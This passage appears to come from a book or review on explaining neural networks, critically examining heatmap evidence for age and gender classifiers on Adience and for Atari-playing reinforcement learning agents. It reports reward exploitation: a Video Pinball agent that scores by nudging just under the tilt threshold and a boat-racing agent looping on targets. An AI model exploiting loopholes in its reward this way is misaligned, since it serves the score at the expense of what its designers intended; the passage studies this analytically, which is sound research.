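| CaffeNet | ImageNet | In-plane | 51.6 | 45.2 | 6.4 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | Rotation | 52.1 | 48.8 | 3.3 |
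| GoogleNet | Random | In-plane | 54.3 | 44.6 | 9.7 |
| GoogleNet | Random | Rotation | 53.3 | 46.4 | 6.9 |
| GoogleNet | ImageNet | In-plane | 56.2 | 49.4 | 6.8 |
| GoogleNet | ImageNet | Rotation | 57.4 | 53.6 | 3.8 |

Every network did worse on the unfamiliar alignment. The three that had started from random weights and trained on in-plane images scored below the 2014 system's 45.1%, although they had beaten it comfortably on their own test images.

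Many of the new errors were off by two or more age groups. Switching the randomly initialised GoogleNet from in-plane to rotation-aligned images lowered its one-off accuracy from 89.1% to 80.8%, so the share of people it placed two or more groups from their true age rose from 10.9% to 19.2%. With ImageNet weights, the same switch raised this share only from 8.1% to 10.1%.

Networks trained on both versions scored less than a point lower on in-plane test images than on rotation-aligned ones, so the in-plane images still contained nearly everything these networks needed. This is evidence that the swapped images were not simply harder, for instance because stretching had destroyed information about age. Most of the fall in accuracy must come from what the other networks had learned from a single alignment. Training on both versions is also a simple remedy, though it doubles the number of training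 images, which may account for part of the gain in accuracy.

For age, networks trained on in-plane images had the larger drop in every comparison. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the rotation-aligned images, which mostly keep the face's original pose and proportions.

Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the fall in accuracy by 30% to 47% in all four comparisons with random weights. It also slightly lowered CaffeNet's ordinary accuracy for age, so someone choosing between the two versions of CaffeNet by test score would have picked the one that depended more on the alignment.

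Lapuschkin and colleagues somewhat overstate the benefit of pretraining in their summary of these results. They report that both networks with ImageNet weights and rotation alignment "recover" on the wrong test set the accuracy that a randomly initialised network has on the right one. GoogleNet did so for age (53.6% against 53.3%). CaffeNet did so for gender (88.5% against 87.8%) but not for age (48.8% against 52.3%). Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that GoogleNet gained more because its initial weights were better. On ImageNet itself, the right category was missing from GoogleNet's five best guesses for 6.6% of images, compared with 19.6% for CaffeNet.

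Gender prediction depended less on alignment. The randomly initialised GoogleNet's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 83.5% when trained on in-plane images and from 88.9% to 86.0% when trained on rotation-aligned ones. With ImageNet weights, it fell by only 1.4 and 1.6 points.

The swap measures dependence on the alignment as a whole, so it cannot identify which features are responsible. Stretched heads are one possible cause, but the two versions also differ in where the eyes and mouth lie in the frame and in how often the alignment fails. The paper also does not break the results down by age group, so it is unclear whether children account for most of the fall.

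### What the heatmaps showed

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP heatmaps to identify the features the networks relied on. For gender, they compared two GoogleNets on the same example photographs. The one trained from random weights relied on a few isolated features, mainly eyebrows and lips for women, and nose, chin and uncovered ears for men. The one pretrained on ImageNet used larger parts of the face together. This fits the swap results for gender, where the pretrained GoogleNet lost less accuracy. When a network relies on a few details and the alignment changes them, it has little other information to use.

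For age, the researchers compared two versions of VGG-16. With IMDB-WIKI weights, the relevance lay mostly on facial features. With only ImageNet weights, some of it lay on the background and on clothing. When both versions had trained on both alignments, the first was also more accurate, at 62.8% compared with 56.5%. IMDB-WIKI had given the first version several hundred thousand extra examples of faces with known ages. These alone could account for the 6.3-point difference, so the second version's use of background and clothing may not have caused it.

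The evidence for these cues is a small number of selected heatmaps. Nobody covered the clothes or replaced the background to see whether the age estimates changed, and the swap test did not include VGG-16. The researchers could have used the outside-to-inside ratio $\mu$ from the horse study to measure reliance on the surroundings across the whole dataset, but they do not report it.

A later description of apparently the same network shows why the choice of examples matters. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that shares researchers with the earlier work, uses age estimation on Adience as a worked example. Its VGG-16 with ImageNet weights has the same 56.5% accuracy, yet the review concludes from the heatmaps of one man that the classifier had learned to ignore the background.

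Comparing heatmaps from different networks is even harder. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that deeper networks had higher accuracy and better-structured heatmaps. They also note that smaller filters in the lowest layers produce smoother heatmaps, even though they adjusted the LRP rules for those layers to make the networks comparable. VGG-16 has very small filters, so a tidy heatmap may partly reflect its design and doesn't necessarily mean that the network uses the face more sensibly.

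### Shirt collars and uncovered ears

Researchers later studied another cue for gender in Adience, the shirt collar. Collars are common in the photographs of men and quite rare in those of women. The network, again a VGG-16 with ImageNet weights, classified gender correctly in 94.02% of test photographs.

To test the cue, the researchers used photographs of men with and without collars to compute a direction in the network's internal activations that separated the two sets. When they added this direction to the test photographs' activations at layer 10, the average probability of "male" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. When they did the same with the raw pixels, the probability fell to 0.32, so a direction in pixel space did not capture the collar.

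This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it covers the whole test set and shows that the direction affects the answer. It is less direct than pasting a collar into a photograph because the direction may also represent other things. Here it also represented uncovered ears, which lost relevance along with collars when the researchers suppressed the direction to remove the cue. Men with visible collars often have visible ears, so the two sets of photographs probably differed in both. The rise to 0.94 is therefore the joint effect of collars, ears and perhaps other features that go with them.

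In one photograph, the network treated a woman's pearl necklace as a collar and labelled her as male. It classified her correctly once the researchers suppressed the direction. In another photograph, the direction responded to the outline of a woman's long hair.

The 2017 heatmaps had already highlighted uncovered ears, but in a GoogleNet trained from random weights. The same cue appeared again in a network that started from ImageNet weights, which suggests that general pretraining does not reliably prevent a network from using such cues. ImageNet features do not help a network learn to ignore ears and collars, because these are context, like the water around the boats, and they do correlate with the label "male" in these photographs.

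### The claim that smiling counts against old age

The best-known finding about age estimation is that a network had learned that old people do not laugh. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a report on automated analysis of images and other media, attributes this finding to the 2017 study, but the text of that study does not mention smiling or laughing. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists several other Clever Hans predictors but does not mention smiling or laughing either.

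An earlier paper by some of the same researchers points to quite different features. In *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016), Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues examined heatmaps from a network that other researchers had trained to estimate age. In two photographs of old people, the heatmaps marked sagging eyelids, wrinkles around the eyes and an earlobe as evidence of old age. Grey hair counted in some cases. They found teeth relevant to all age groups and did not report that a smile counted against old age.

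The claim does appear in slides for the *Tutorial on Interpretable Deep Learning* at ICIP 2018, an image processing conference. The slides credit the 2017 study and show heatmaps for VGG-16 with ImageNet weights and with IMDB-WIKI weights. The 2017 paper includes heatmaps for the same comparison, so the claim may simply describe what the researchers had noticed in them.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* gives a much fuller account, with heatmaps for four photographs from Adience. One is of a woman labelled 60 or over, and three are of a man labelled 48–53 whose smile varies in strength. Each heatmap explains the network's score for the 60-or-over group. In the network pretrained only on ImageNet, a broad smile had negative relevance for this group, and almost everything else in the faces had positive relevance.

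The review attributes the model's use of smiles as an age cue to the extreme imbalance between age groups in Adience. If the training data contain hardly any smiling old people, a smile becomes a useful sign that someone is younger. The researchers then added a round of pretraining on IMDB-WIKI, assuming that photographs of celebrities at public events would include more smiling older people. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.0% and one-off accuracy from 90.0% to 96.0%. In the same four photographs, the smile no longer counted as evidence against the oldest age group.

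This is weak evidence for a claim about the whole model. The four photographs show only two people, and one of them, a man, is under 60, so evidence against "60 or over" pushes the network towards the right answer for him. The review gives no scores for his three photographs, so it is unclear whether his estimated age fell as his smile grew. It also gives no count of smiles by age group for either Adience or IMDB-WIKI, although the explanation depends on those counts. The rise in accuracy does not confirm the explanation, because the network also learned a great deal from IMDB-WIKI about age that is unrelated to smiling.

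The result also depends on the choice of LRP rules. The researchers first applied the epsilon rule to every layer, which produced heatmaps that were hard to read because positive and negative relevance alternated so often. They then used different rules for different layers, which gave clearer heatmaps. In one of these, baldness counted as evidence for the 0–2 and 60-or-over age groups and against the 25–32 group. That makes sense, but it doesn't guarantee that the sign of the relevance on a mouth is right.

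An intervention test is especially important here because a smile also deepens the wrinkles around the eyes, which were evidence for old age in the heatmaps of Arbabzadah and colleagues. They used a different network, but if VGG-16 used the same wrinkles, smiling could lower the score for old age through the mouth and raise it through the eyes. Only the change in the total score would show which effect is larger.

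Arbabzadah and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind for happiness. They had retrained age and gender networks to predict how happy a person looks, using 1,111 photographs with human ratings. They then painted over parts of a sample face in skin colour, which avoids the hard edges of a black patch. Covering the mouth clearly lowered the predicted happiness, whether the network had first been trained on age or on gender. Covering the eyes did not, and sometimes raised it. The same test could be run on predicted age, though covering the mouth would hide the wrinkles around it as well as the smile.

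A better edit would change only the smile. Networks that generate realistic faces make this feasible. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) used one such generator, StyleGAN2, to study models that classify smiles, estimate age and classify perceived gender. For age, it compared interactive explanations with static ones, such as integrated gradients, on four faces. Such a generator could produce many pairs of the same face with and without a smile, and the average difference in estimated age would test the claim directly. The edits would need checking, because a generator that had learned to associate smiles with youth might make the smiling face look younger in other ways.

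Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports only the claim that a broad smile counted against "60 or over" in a few photographs, according to one set of LRP rules. The broader claim about the network is a reasonable hypothesis, but popular accounts present it as an established fact.

In the improved network, glasses on men became evidence for the higher age groups, a cue that the extra pretraining seems to have introduced. The review treats this as another Clever Hans strategy and recommends repeating the cycle of checking and correcting. The evidence for this cue is of the same kind as for the smile. Whether using it is an error depends on the purpose. Older people are more likely to wear glasses, so the cue might be useful for sorting a photo archive, but it would be a serious weakness in an age check because a teenager could pass by wearing glasses.

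People reading heatmaps must do much of the interpretation themselves. *Facial Age Estimation* (2025), a roadmap for developing and regulating the technology, notes that explanations of images may not correspond to concepts that people can describe. If a heatmap highlights the mouth, the model could be responding to a smile, visible teeth, lipstick or the lines beside the lips. The roadmap mentions models designed to be explainable as an alternative, but warns that their openness could make them easier to circumvent.

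## Video Pinball and Breakout

The models in the horse and face studies labelled one photograph at a time, whereas an agent that plays a video game makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one affects the images it receives next. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to study agents for two Atari 2600 games. Their Video Pinball agent scored without using the flippers. Their Breakout agent dug tunnels through a wall of bricks, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of strategy.

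### The deep Q-network

Both agents were deep Q-networks, a design that DeepMind researchers had published in *Nature* in 2015. The network's input is the last four frames of the game, since a single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. Each frame is in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Three convolutional and two fully connected layers turn this input into one number for each possible action. In Breakout, the actions are moving left, moving right, doing nothing and "fire", which puts a new ball into play.

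Each number, written $Q(s, a)$, predicts the long-term reward if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent picks the action with the highest number and repeats it for four frames, about as long as a person takes to press a button. One time in ten, it picks an action at random instead. Early in training, all its actions are random.

There are no labelled examples of correct Q-values, so the network learns by making its own predictions consistent with each other. If an action earns a reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the best possible Q-values satisfy

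$$Q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, an action earns 1 point, and the highest prediction in the next situation is 10. The target is then $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. If the network had predicted 9.5, training moves that prediction towards 10. Over many updates, a reward late in the game raises the predicted value of the moves that lead to it. The updates use random batches from a replay memory, which stores the agent's most recent million steps.

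To explain a decision, Lapuschkin and colleagues started LRP from the Q-value of the network's highest-rated action. They used the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and the weights-only rule in the lowest layer. They then summed the relevance over the four frames and enlarged the result to the size of the game screen. With $\beta = 0$, the explanation cannot mark any part of the screen as evidence against an action. Critics later argued that some LRP rules largely ignore a network's later layers.

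A heatmap of this kind explains why the predicted reward is high, which can differ from why the agent preferred one action to another. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured how much the choice of action mattered with

$$\Delta q = \frac{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}{q_{\max}}$$

If the best action has a value of 5.0 and the worst 4.9, $\Delta q$ is 0.02. The network then predicts at least 98% of the best action's reward whatever the agent does next, so the heatmap mostly shows what makes the situation promising. In Breakout, the fully trained network's $\Delta q$ was close to zero except when a falling ball had reached the height at which the paddle had to respond. Relevance on a distant part of the screen is therefore weak evidence that the agent is aiming there.

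### Video Pinball without the flippers

Pinball players normally use the flippers at the bottom of the table to keep the ball in play. Video Pinball also lets the player nudge the table, but penalises too much nudging as a "tilt". The trained agent steered the ball entirely by nudging it, and stayed below the tilt threshold. Its play had four stages:

1. The agent nudged the ball towards a pipe at the top right. The relevance lay on the ball and the pipe.
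2. It sent the ball through this pipe exactly four times. Each pass scored points and changed the icons at the bottom of the screen, where there was now relevance too. The fourth pass earned an extra ball, and no more extra balls were available until the agent lost one.
3. The screen flashed white, the relevance on the icons disappeared, and relevance built up on a pipe at the top left. The agent nudged the ball across.
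4. It bounced the ball through the left pipe over and over. Each pass scored as much as a pass on the right and also increased a bonus that the game pays out when the player loses the ball.

The flippers had no visible relevance at any stage. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the agent could score "indefinitely" in this way, but it lost control of the ball during the about 95 seconds of play they recorded. They grouped the heatmaps from this recording with SpRAy. The agent spent roughly 30% of the time on the right-hand pipe and 50% in the loop on the left before it made a mistake and the ball bounced away. It then had to bring the ball back under control. SpRAy split the loop into two groups, one with the ball high and one with it low.

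Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that a heatmap from a single game shows that the agent ignores the flippers, whereas an observer would have to watch many games to learn this. A log of the agent's button presses would show more directly whether it ever used them. The heatmap adds evidence that the flippers' appearance on the screen had little effect on the predictions, but nobody reports hiding the flippers to confirm this.

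They also call the agent's behaviour highly strategic, because it secured an extra ball before building up a bonus. Whether it was strategic depends partly on how its training defined reward. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) note in *ToyBox* that typical implementations reduce every change in an Atari score to +1, 0 or −1. If the pinball agent's training did this, a large bonus earned no more reward than a single pass through a pipe, so its size cannot explain the move to the left. The agent might have moved because it could score more often there.

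### Whether the agent was cheating

Lapuschkin and colleagues write in their main text that the network "learned to abuse" the nudging threshold, and they class the case as a game loophole. In the appendix they are more lenient, since the agent kept to the rules and did what its training rewarded. Human players who break the unwritten rules of fair play may find that nobody wants to play with them, but an agent faces no such consequence unless someone builds it into the game or the reward. They conclude that nudging is, from the agent's point of view, a clever way to maximise reward.

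The agent's strategy in Video Pinball and its tunnel digging in Breakout both use a feature of the game to collect points with little risk, and neither breaks a rule. People admire the tunnel because good human players dig it too. The difference between the two strategies therefore comes from human habits, and a heatmap cannot show it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also mention a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The designers had chosen a poor reward, because they wanted the boat to race but rewarded it for hitting targets. The reward in pinball is less clearly mistaken, since pinball players want a high score. If the game's designers made a mistake, it was setting the tilt threshold too loosely.

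In practice, the nudging strategy would not transfer to a real pinball table, where a few strong shoves trigger the tilt mechanism and the agent would probably lose quickly. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the agent to do well in the video game only until an update prevents excessive nudging. Nudging, like the horse tag, works only as long as the training conditions continue.

### Ball, paddle and tunnel in Breakout

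In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and earns points for each brick the ball removes. If the ball breaks through the wall, it can bounce between the bricks and the ceiling and remove many bricks quickly.

The fully trained agent's heatmaps changed during a game. At first the relevance was almost entirely on the ball, and briefly on the paddle when the ball came down close to it. After the ball reached the third row of bricks, which doubles its speed, the agent began to aim at the leftmost column and relevance appeared there. Once the agent had opened a tunnel, a cloud of relevance stayed above the wall even while the ball was below it. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted this cloud as a clear sign of the agent's strategy.

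To examine how the strategy had developed, they then trained six networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved a copy of every network after each epoch. They recorded a game by a fully trained network and gave all the copies the same frames from early and late in that game, because the early copies would hardly ever have reached a tunnel in games of their own.

For each frame, they measured the relative relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel:

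$$r = \frac{R_{\text{obj}}}{R_{\text{all}}} \cdot \frac{A_{\text{all}}}{A_{\text{obj}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{obj}}$ is the relevance that falls on the object, and $A_{\text{obj}}$ is the number of pixels the object covers. $R_{\text{all}}$ and $A_{\text{all}}$ are the same quantities for the whole frame.

An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. If an object covers 70 of them and has 8% of the relevance, then $r = 0.08 \times 7056 / 70$, or about 8, so its pixels are on average about eight times as relevant as those of the whole frame. Dividing by the total relevance makes copies of the network comparable, because better-trained networks generally predict higher Q-values and so have higher total relevance.

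Relevance on the ball rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well. Relevance on the paddle followed a few epochs later. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the ball was easier to learn because its movement directly predicts a change in score, while the paddle affects the score only later, by keeping the ball in play. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise around epoch 40 and levelled off around epoch 80.

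For this measure, Lapuschkin and colleagues counted only the cleared parts of the leftmost and rightmost columns as "tunnel". A rise could therefore mean that the network recognises tunnels in general, or that it has learned that gaps at the edges lead to points.

They were unsure how to interpret the result. Digging a tunnel brings a reward only many steps later, so it looks like planning. But reinforcement learning is designed to favour actions with delayed rewards, so one could argue that the only intelligence is in the design of the training. They thought a failure late in the game supported this more sceptical view.

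### A lost ball and a deadlock

When the fully trained agent lost a ball late in the game, it often failed to put a new one into play. In the recorded example, the agent moved the paddle right to catch the ball, missed, and kept choosing "right". The paddle was already half hidden at the edge of the screen and could go no further, so the image stopped changing. Because the network always gives the same output for the same four frames, the agent never switched to another action.

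In the heatmaps, relevance on the paddle peaked about ten steps before the deadlock, as the agent moved to intercept the ball. It rose again slightly when the ball went past, then fell to almost nothing.

Only a random action could break the deadlock. If the random choices are spread evenly over the four actions, the agent presses "fire" by chance in about one decision in 40. At four frames per decision and 60 frames a second, the average wait is less than three seconds. Random actions would turn a permanent failure into a short pause that would hardly affect the final score.

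Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the deadlock to a lack of training examples in which the agent had to restart with few bricks left. The agent had learned to press "fire" at the start of a game but did not do so in this rarer situation. Foley and colleagues saw another kind of stall in agents they had trained with PPO, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. These agents sometimes hit the ball straight up and down in the middle of the screen repeatedly, without making progress.

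### Other networks and replay memories

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the Breakout analysis with two other networks, DeepMind's earlier design and a small network with only one fully connected layer.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Relevance on ball and paddle | Relevance on tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 design | 3 | 2 | Early | Rises from about epoch 40 |
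| Earlier design | 2 | 2 | About 5 epochs later | Rises in two stages and ends higher |
| Small network | 3 | 1 | Very early | Stays low throughout training |

They suggest that a network with fewer convolutional layers takes longer to recognise the objects but can still develop a strategy afterwards. The small network recognised the objects quickly but never played as well as a person and returned the ball only three times out of four.

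This last figure allows another explanation for the missing tunnel. An agent that returns three balls in four has about a 6% chance of returning ten in a row, so it rarely gets far enough to open a tunnel. The small network may have been able to learn about tunnels but had too little experience of them. Training it on games recorded by a better agent would help distinguish between the two explanations.

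The size of the replay memory affected when the shift occurred. With a memory of 50,000 steps, relevance moved to the tunnel earlier but more gradually, and less of it ended up there. With a memory of five million steps, the shift came later and more abruptly, and more relevance ended up on the tunnel than with either smaller memory. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the delay to the many poorly played early games that stay in a large memory. A small memory discards those games sooner but cannot hold enough examples of good late play.

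### No tunnel in the sensitivity maps

The researchers also analysed the same networks and frames with sensitivity analysis. The maps were more blurred and highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself, roughly where the ball would have to be to change the prediction most. They showed no response to the tunnel at any point in training.

Lapuschkin and colleagues see this as an advantage of LRP, because sensitivity analysis misses the change in strategy. But they assume that the tunnel matters to the network, which is the point in question. Both maps could be accurate, because the tunnel might contribute to the network's predicted reward even if slightly brightening a few pixels inside it would barely change that prediction.

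Some of the relevance on the narrow tunnel could also be due to the bricks beside it, because the rule in the lowest layer ignores the pixel values and spreads relevance over the whole 8-by-8 patch that each filter covers. Filling in the tunnel and comparing the Q-values would show more clearly whether the tunnel itself matters, but the paper does not report such a test.

### Moving the tunnel

Foley and colleagues built ToyBox to make such experiments possible. The usual Atari emulator runs the original game program, whose contents researchers cannot easily rearrange. ToyBox contains rewritten versions of the games, which researchers can pause, alter and restart.

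They tested whether an agent would "eagerly" open tunnels in Breakout. For each brick, they removed the other bricks in its column, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel. They measured how long the agent took to hit the remaining brick, with 30 trials for each position. An agent that looks for tunnels should finish one quickly wherever the remaining brick is.

Foley and colleagues ran the test on two PPO agents. Both sent the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. The first, trained for 10 million steps, favoured the right side, and the second, trained for 50 million, favoured the centre column. The second agent averaged 777 points out of a possible 864. They concluded that the idea that these agents seek tunnels was "completely unsupported". Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in a longer paper also called *Toybox*, report the same pattern for a PPO agent that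 cleared the centre column very quickly.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used ToyBox to test claims based on heatmaps, which they call saliency maps. They first surveyed papers that used these maps to explain game-playing agents, and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Of these claims, 40 were proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour. Only 3 came with any further experimental evidence. The survey included several claims about tunnels in Breakout, but not the work of Lapuschkin and colleagues.

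Nikulin and colleagues, who made one of these claims, had already speculated about a simpler explanation, that their agent had no concept of digging a tunnel and just kept hitting wherever it had broken through before.

Atrey and colleagues trained agents with A2C, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, and produced saliency maps in three ways. Jacobian saliency uses gradients, much like sensitivity analysis. Perturbation saliency blurs a small region and records the change in output, and object saliency masks a whole object instead. All three describe the effect of changing pixels, but Atrey and colleagues wanted to change the state of the game, so that the game itself would draw the new image the agent received.

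They began with a Breakout frame in which the tunnel was highly salient. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the saliency should have followed the tunnel when they moved it. They shifted the wall of bricks sideways, either keeping the ball and paddle in place or moving them to the far left. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Mirroring the bricks, alone or together with the ball and paddle, did not preserve the saliency pattern either. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position and not just its presence.

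This result rules out a general response to tunnels in their agent, but the agent may still have learned to open one particular tunnel, because it would then also respond differently when the bricks moved. Atrey and colleagues measured saliency in this experiment, not where the agent then sent the ball, so the results of Foley and colleagues are better evidence about aiming.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

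The other two tests used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a maze of passages while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's figure. The score is an unintended cue, since the designers meant it to inform human players, but it could be useful to the agent. Amidar is deterministic, and Tosch and colleagues observed that its enemies seem to move in fixed loops, so the agent may use the score as a clock to determine which memorised move comes next.

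Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes affected the total reward over 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early. Resetting or randomising the score lowered the reward most clearly. The saliency of the score, however, followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. The size of the change in saliency correlated only weakly with the change in reward, at between 0.04 and 0.27 for object saliency. The main text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but according to the p-values in the appendix, all but the one for the fixed score are significant, so there is probably some relationship.

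Atrey and colleagues present this as a failure of saliency maps, because similar maps accompanied very different behaviour. The maps were also partly successful, because they pointed to an unintended cue, the score, and an intervention test confirmed that changing it affected the agent's play. But the maps could not show how the agent used the score, and an unfamiliar number on the screen may have disrupted the network for reasons unrelated to a memorised route.

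Atrey and colleagues last tested whether enemies became more salient as they approached the player, as they seemed to. In 1,000 frames of recorded play, object saliency showed no consistent relationship with distance. Perturbation saliency rose a little as enemies came closer, with correlations with distance between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations weakened to between −0.13 and 0.13. Distance therefore probably did not cause the pattern in the recorded play.

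### What remains of the two readings

None of these experiments used LRP or a deep Q-network, so they do not directly refute Lapuschkin and colleagues. They do show that a highlighted tunnel is unreliable evidence that an agent looks for tunnels. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew that conclusion from the highlighting without moving the tunnel to test it.

The agent did dig tunnels, and relevance on the edge columns rose during training. A learned habit of sending the ball to the left would explain both, and it would also fit the deadlock, in which the agent failed as soon as the situation became unfamiliar. A researcher could test whether the agent learned something more general by giving it boards with an almost finished tunnel in other columns and recording where it sends the ball. Until then, it is doubtful that the agent learned a strategy, although the word fairly describes what it achieved.

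The pinball interpretation is better supported because its main claim is about behaviour. The recording shows the agent steering the ball with nudges and looping it through the pipe, whether or not the heatmaps are right. The claim that the agent counts its passes by tracking the icons is much less certain because only the heatmaps support it. The agent might instead respond to the white flash after the fourth pass. A researcher could test this by changing the icons after two passes, without the flash, and checking whether the agent leaves the right-hand pipe early.

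## Later game-playing agents: Pong and CoinRun

When a heatmap highlights a tunnel in Breakout, nobody knows beforehand whether the tunnel matters to the agent. In one experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a cue to the screen themselves. Researchers later examined agents playing Pong and CoinRun, where nobody had planted a cue.

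### Perturbation saliency

Greydanus and colleagues trained their agents with A3C, an algorithm whose network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic predicts future reward. They introduced perturbation saliency, which blurs one small region at a time, and applied it to each output separately. Atrey and colleagues later tested this method. Greydanus and colleagues blurred each region instead of covering it with a grey patch because a patch adds edges and colour, which could also change the output.

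Let $I_t$ be the current frame and $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of it. The mask $M$ is highest at the pixel $(i, j)$ and fades towards 0 with distance. The altered frame is a mixture of the two images:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M) + A(I_t) \odot M$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the frame is blurred near $(i, j)$ and unchanged elsewhere. The actor's saliency at that point is

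$$S_\pi(t, i, j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \left\| \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\|^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of raw scores that the network later turns into action probabilities, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames with only the latest one altered. If blurring the ball changes the scores of three actions from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.4, 1.2 and 0, the saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.36 + 0.04 + 0) = 0.2$. The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. For the critic, they used half the squared change in predicted reward.

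The raw scores gave sharper maps than the probabilities, but they can be misleading. If a blur lowers all three scores by 1, the saliency is 1.5 even though the action probabilities don't change.

Blurring only the latest frame also matters, because these agents had a memory of earlier frames. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. The researchers watched it play and thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency was almost entirely on the agent's own paddle, with hardly any on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

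Here the maps suggested a cue the researchers had not suspected, but the paper reports no test against a different opponent. The agent could also have inferred the ball's position from earlier frames. In another experiment, the researchers shrank the values in the agent's memory by 1%, and its action scores changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. This result fits that explanation, but they caution that the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

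The maps also helped explain why some agents played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors they had cleared of dots instead of the player's figure, and they ignored the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they noticed that it included no penalty for being caught by a ghost. In the racing game Enduro, the agent focused on distant mountains when it should have been tracking a car. Nobody altered the corridors or the mountains to confirm these interpretations.

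### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues planted a cue in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders by adding a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. The brightness of these pixels encoded the action a strong expert agent would choose. The researchers then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices, which an agent could do from the hint pixels alone, without learning anything about the game. Control agents were trained the same way, but their hint pixels had random values, so they had to learn from the game itself.

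By the end of training, both kinds of agent scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games and showed the overfitted agents focusing on the hint pixels.

They then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The students first watched ordinary videos of both agents, then the same videos with the saliency maps on top.

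| Answer | Ordinary video | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted agent | 15 | 8 |
| Control agent | 11 | 18 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

The maps helped, but 13 of the 31 students still did not choose the control agent. When asked what the overfitted agent mainly used, 21 students named the ball after watching the ordinary video, and 21 named the hint pixels after seeing the maps. At least three students therefore noticed the hint pixels without concluding that the other agent was more robust.

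The survey used one pair of agents, and every student saw the maps second, so some may have changed their answers because they had watched the clips again. The task was also easy in one respect, because dots above the playing field are obviously not part of Breakout. In this experiment the maps only illustrated a cue the researchers had added, and Greydanus and colleagues say the result validates the method on regions they already knew to be important.

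### The opponent's paddle in Pong

An unintended cue is harder to recognise when it is a normal part of the game. In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents relied on the opponent's paddle to position their own.

They found this with SCoBots, agents they had designed so that people could read their decisions. A SCoBot works in three steps:

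1. It represents the screen as a list of named objects, such as "player", "ball" and "enemy", with properties such as position and size. In these experiments, software read the objects from the game's memory.
2. It computes relations between the objects from a fixed list that people can understand, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. It chooses an action from these values. A small neural network first learns to do this with PPO, and an algorithm then turns the network into a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is this distance greater than 15 pixels?"

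For one Pong position, the path through the tree depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This surprised the researchers, so they examined how the opponent moves. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a short delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

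This spurious correlation is part of the game, so relying on it did not hurt the agents' scores. The SCoBots averaged a score of 17.2 in Pong (the player's points minus the opponent's), compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play.

The researchers confirmed the finding by changing the game. In one version, the opponent was invisible but still played, and both the SCoBots and agents with ordinary convolutional networks fell to about the level of random play. The decision tree described only the SCoBots, so the researchers could use it to form a hypothesis about the convolutional agents but had to test that hypothesis separately.

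Hiding the opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could disrupt a convolutional network for other reasons. A second version keeps the opponent visible but freezes it after it returns the ball, so its vertical position no longer shows where the ball is going. In this version, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a deep Q-network's score fell from 19 to −15 and a PPO agent's fell from 18 to −15. Since the opponent still looks the same, this is strong evidence that these agents depended on its movement.

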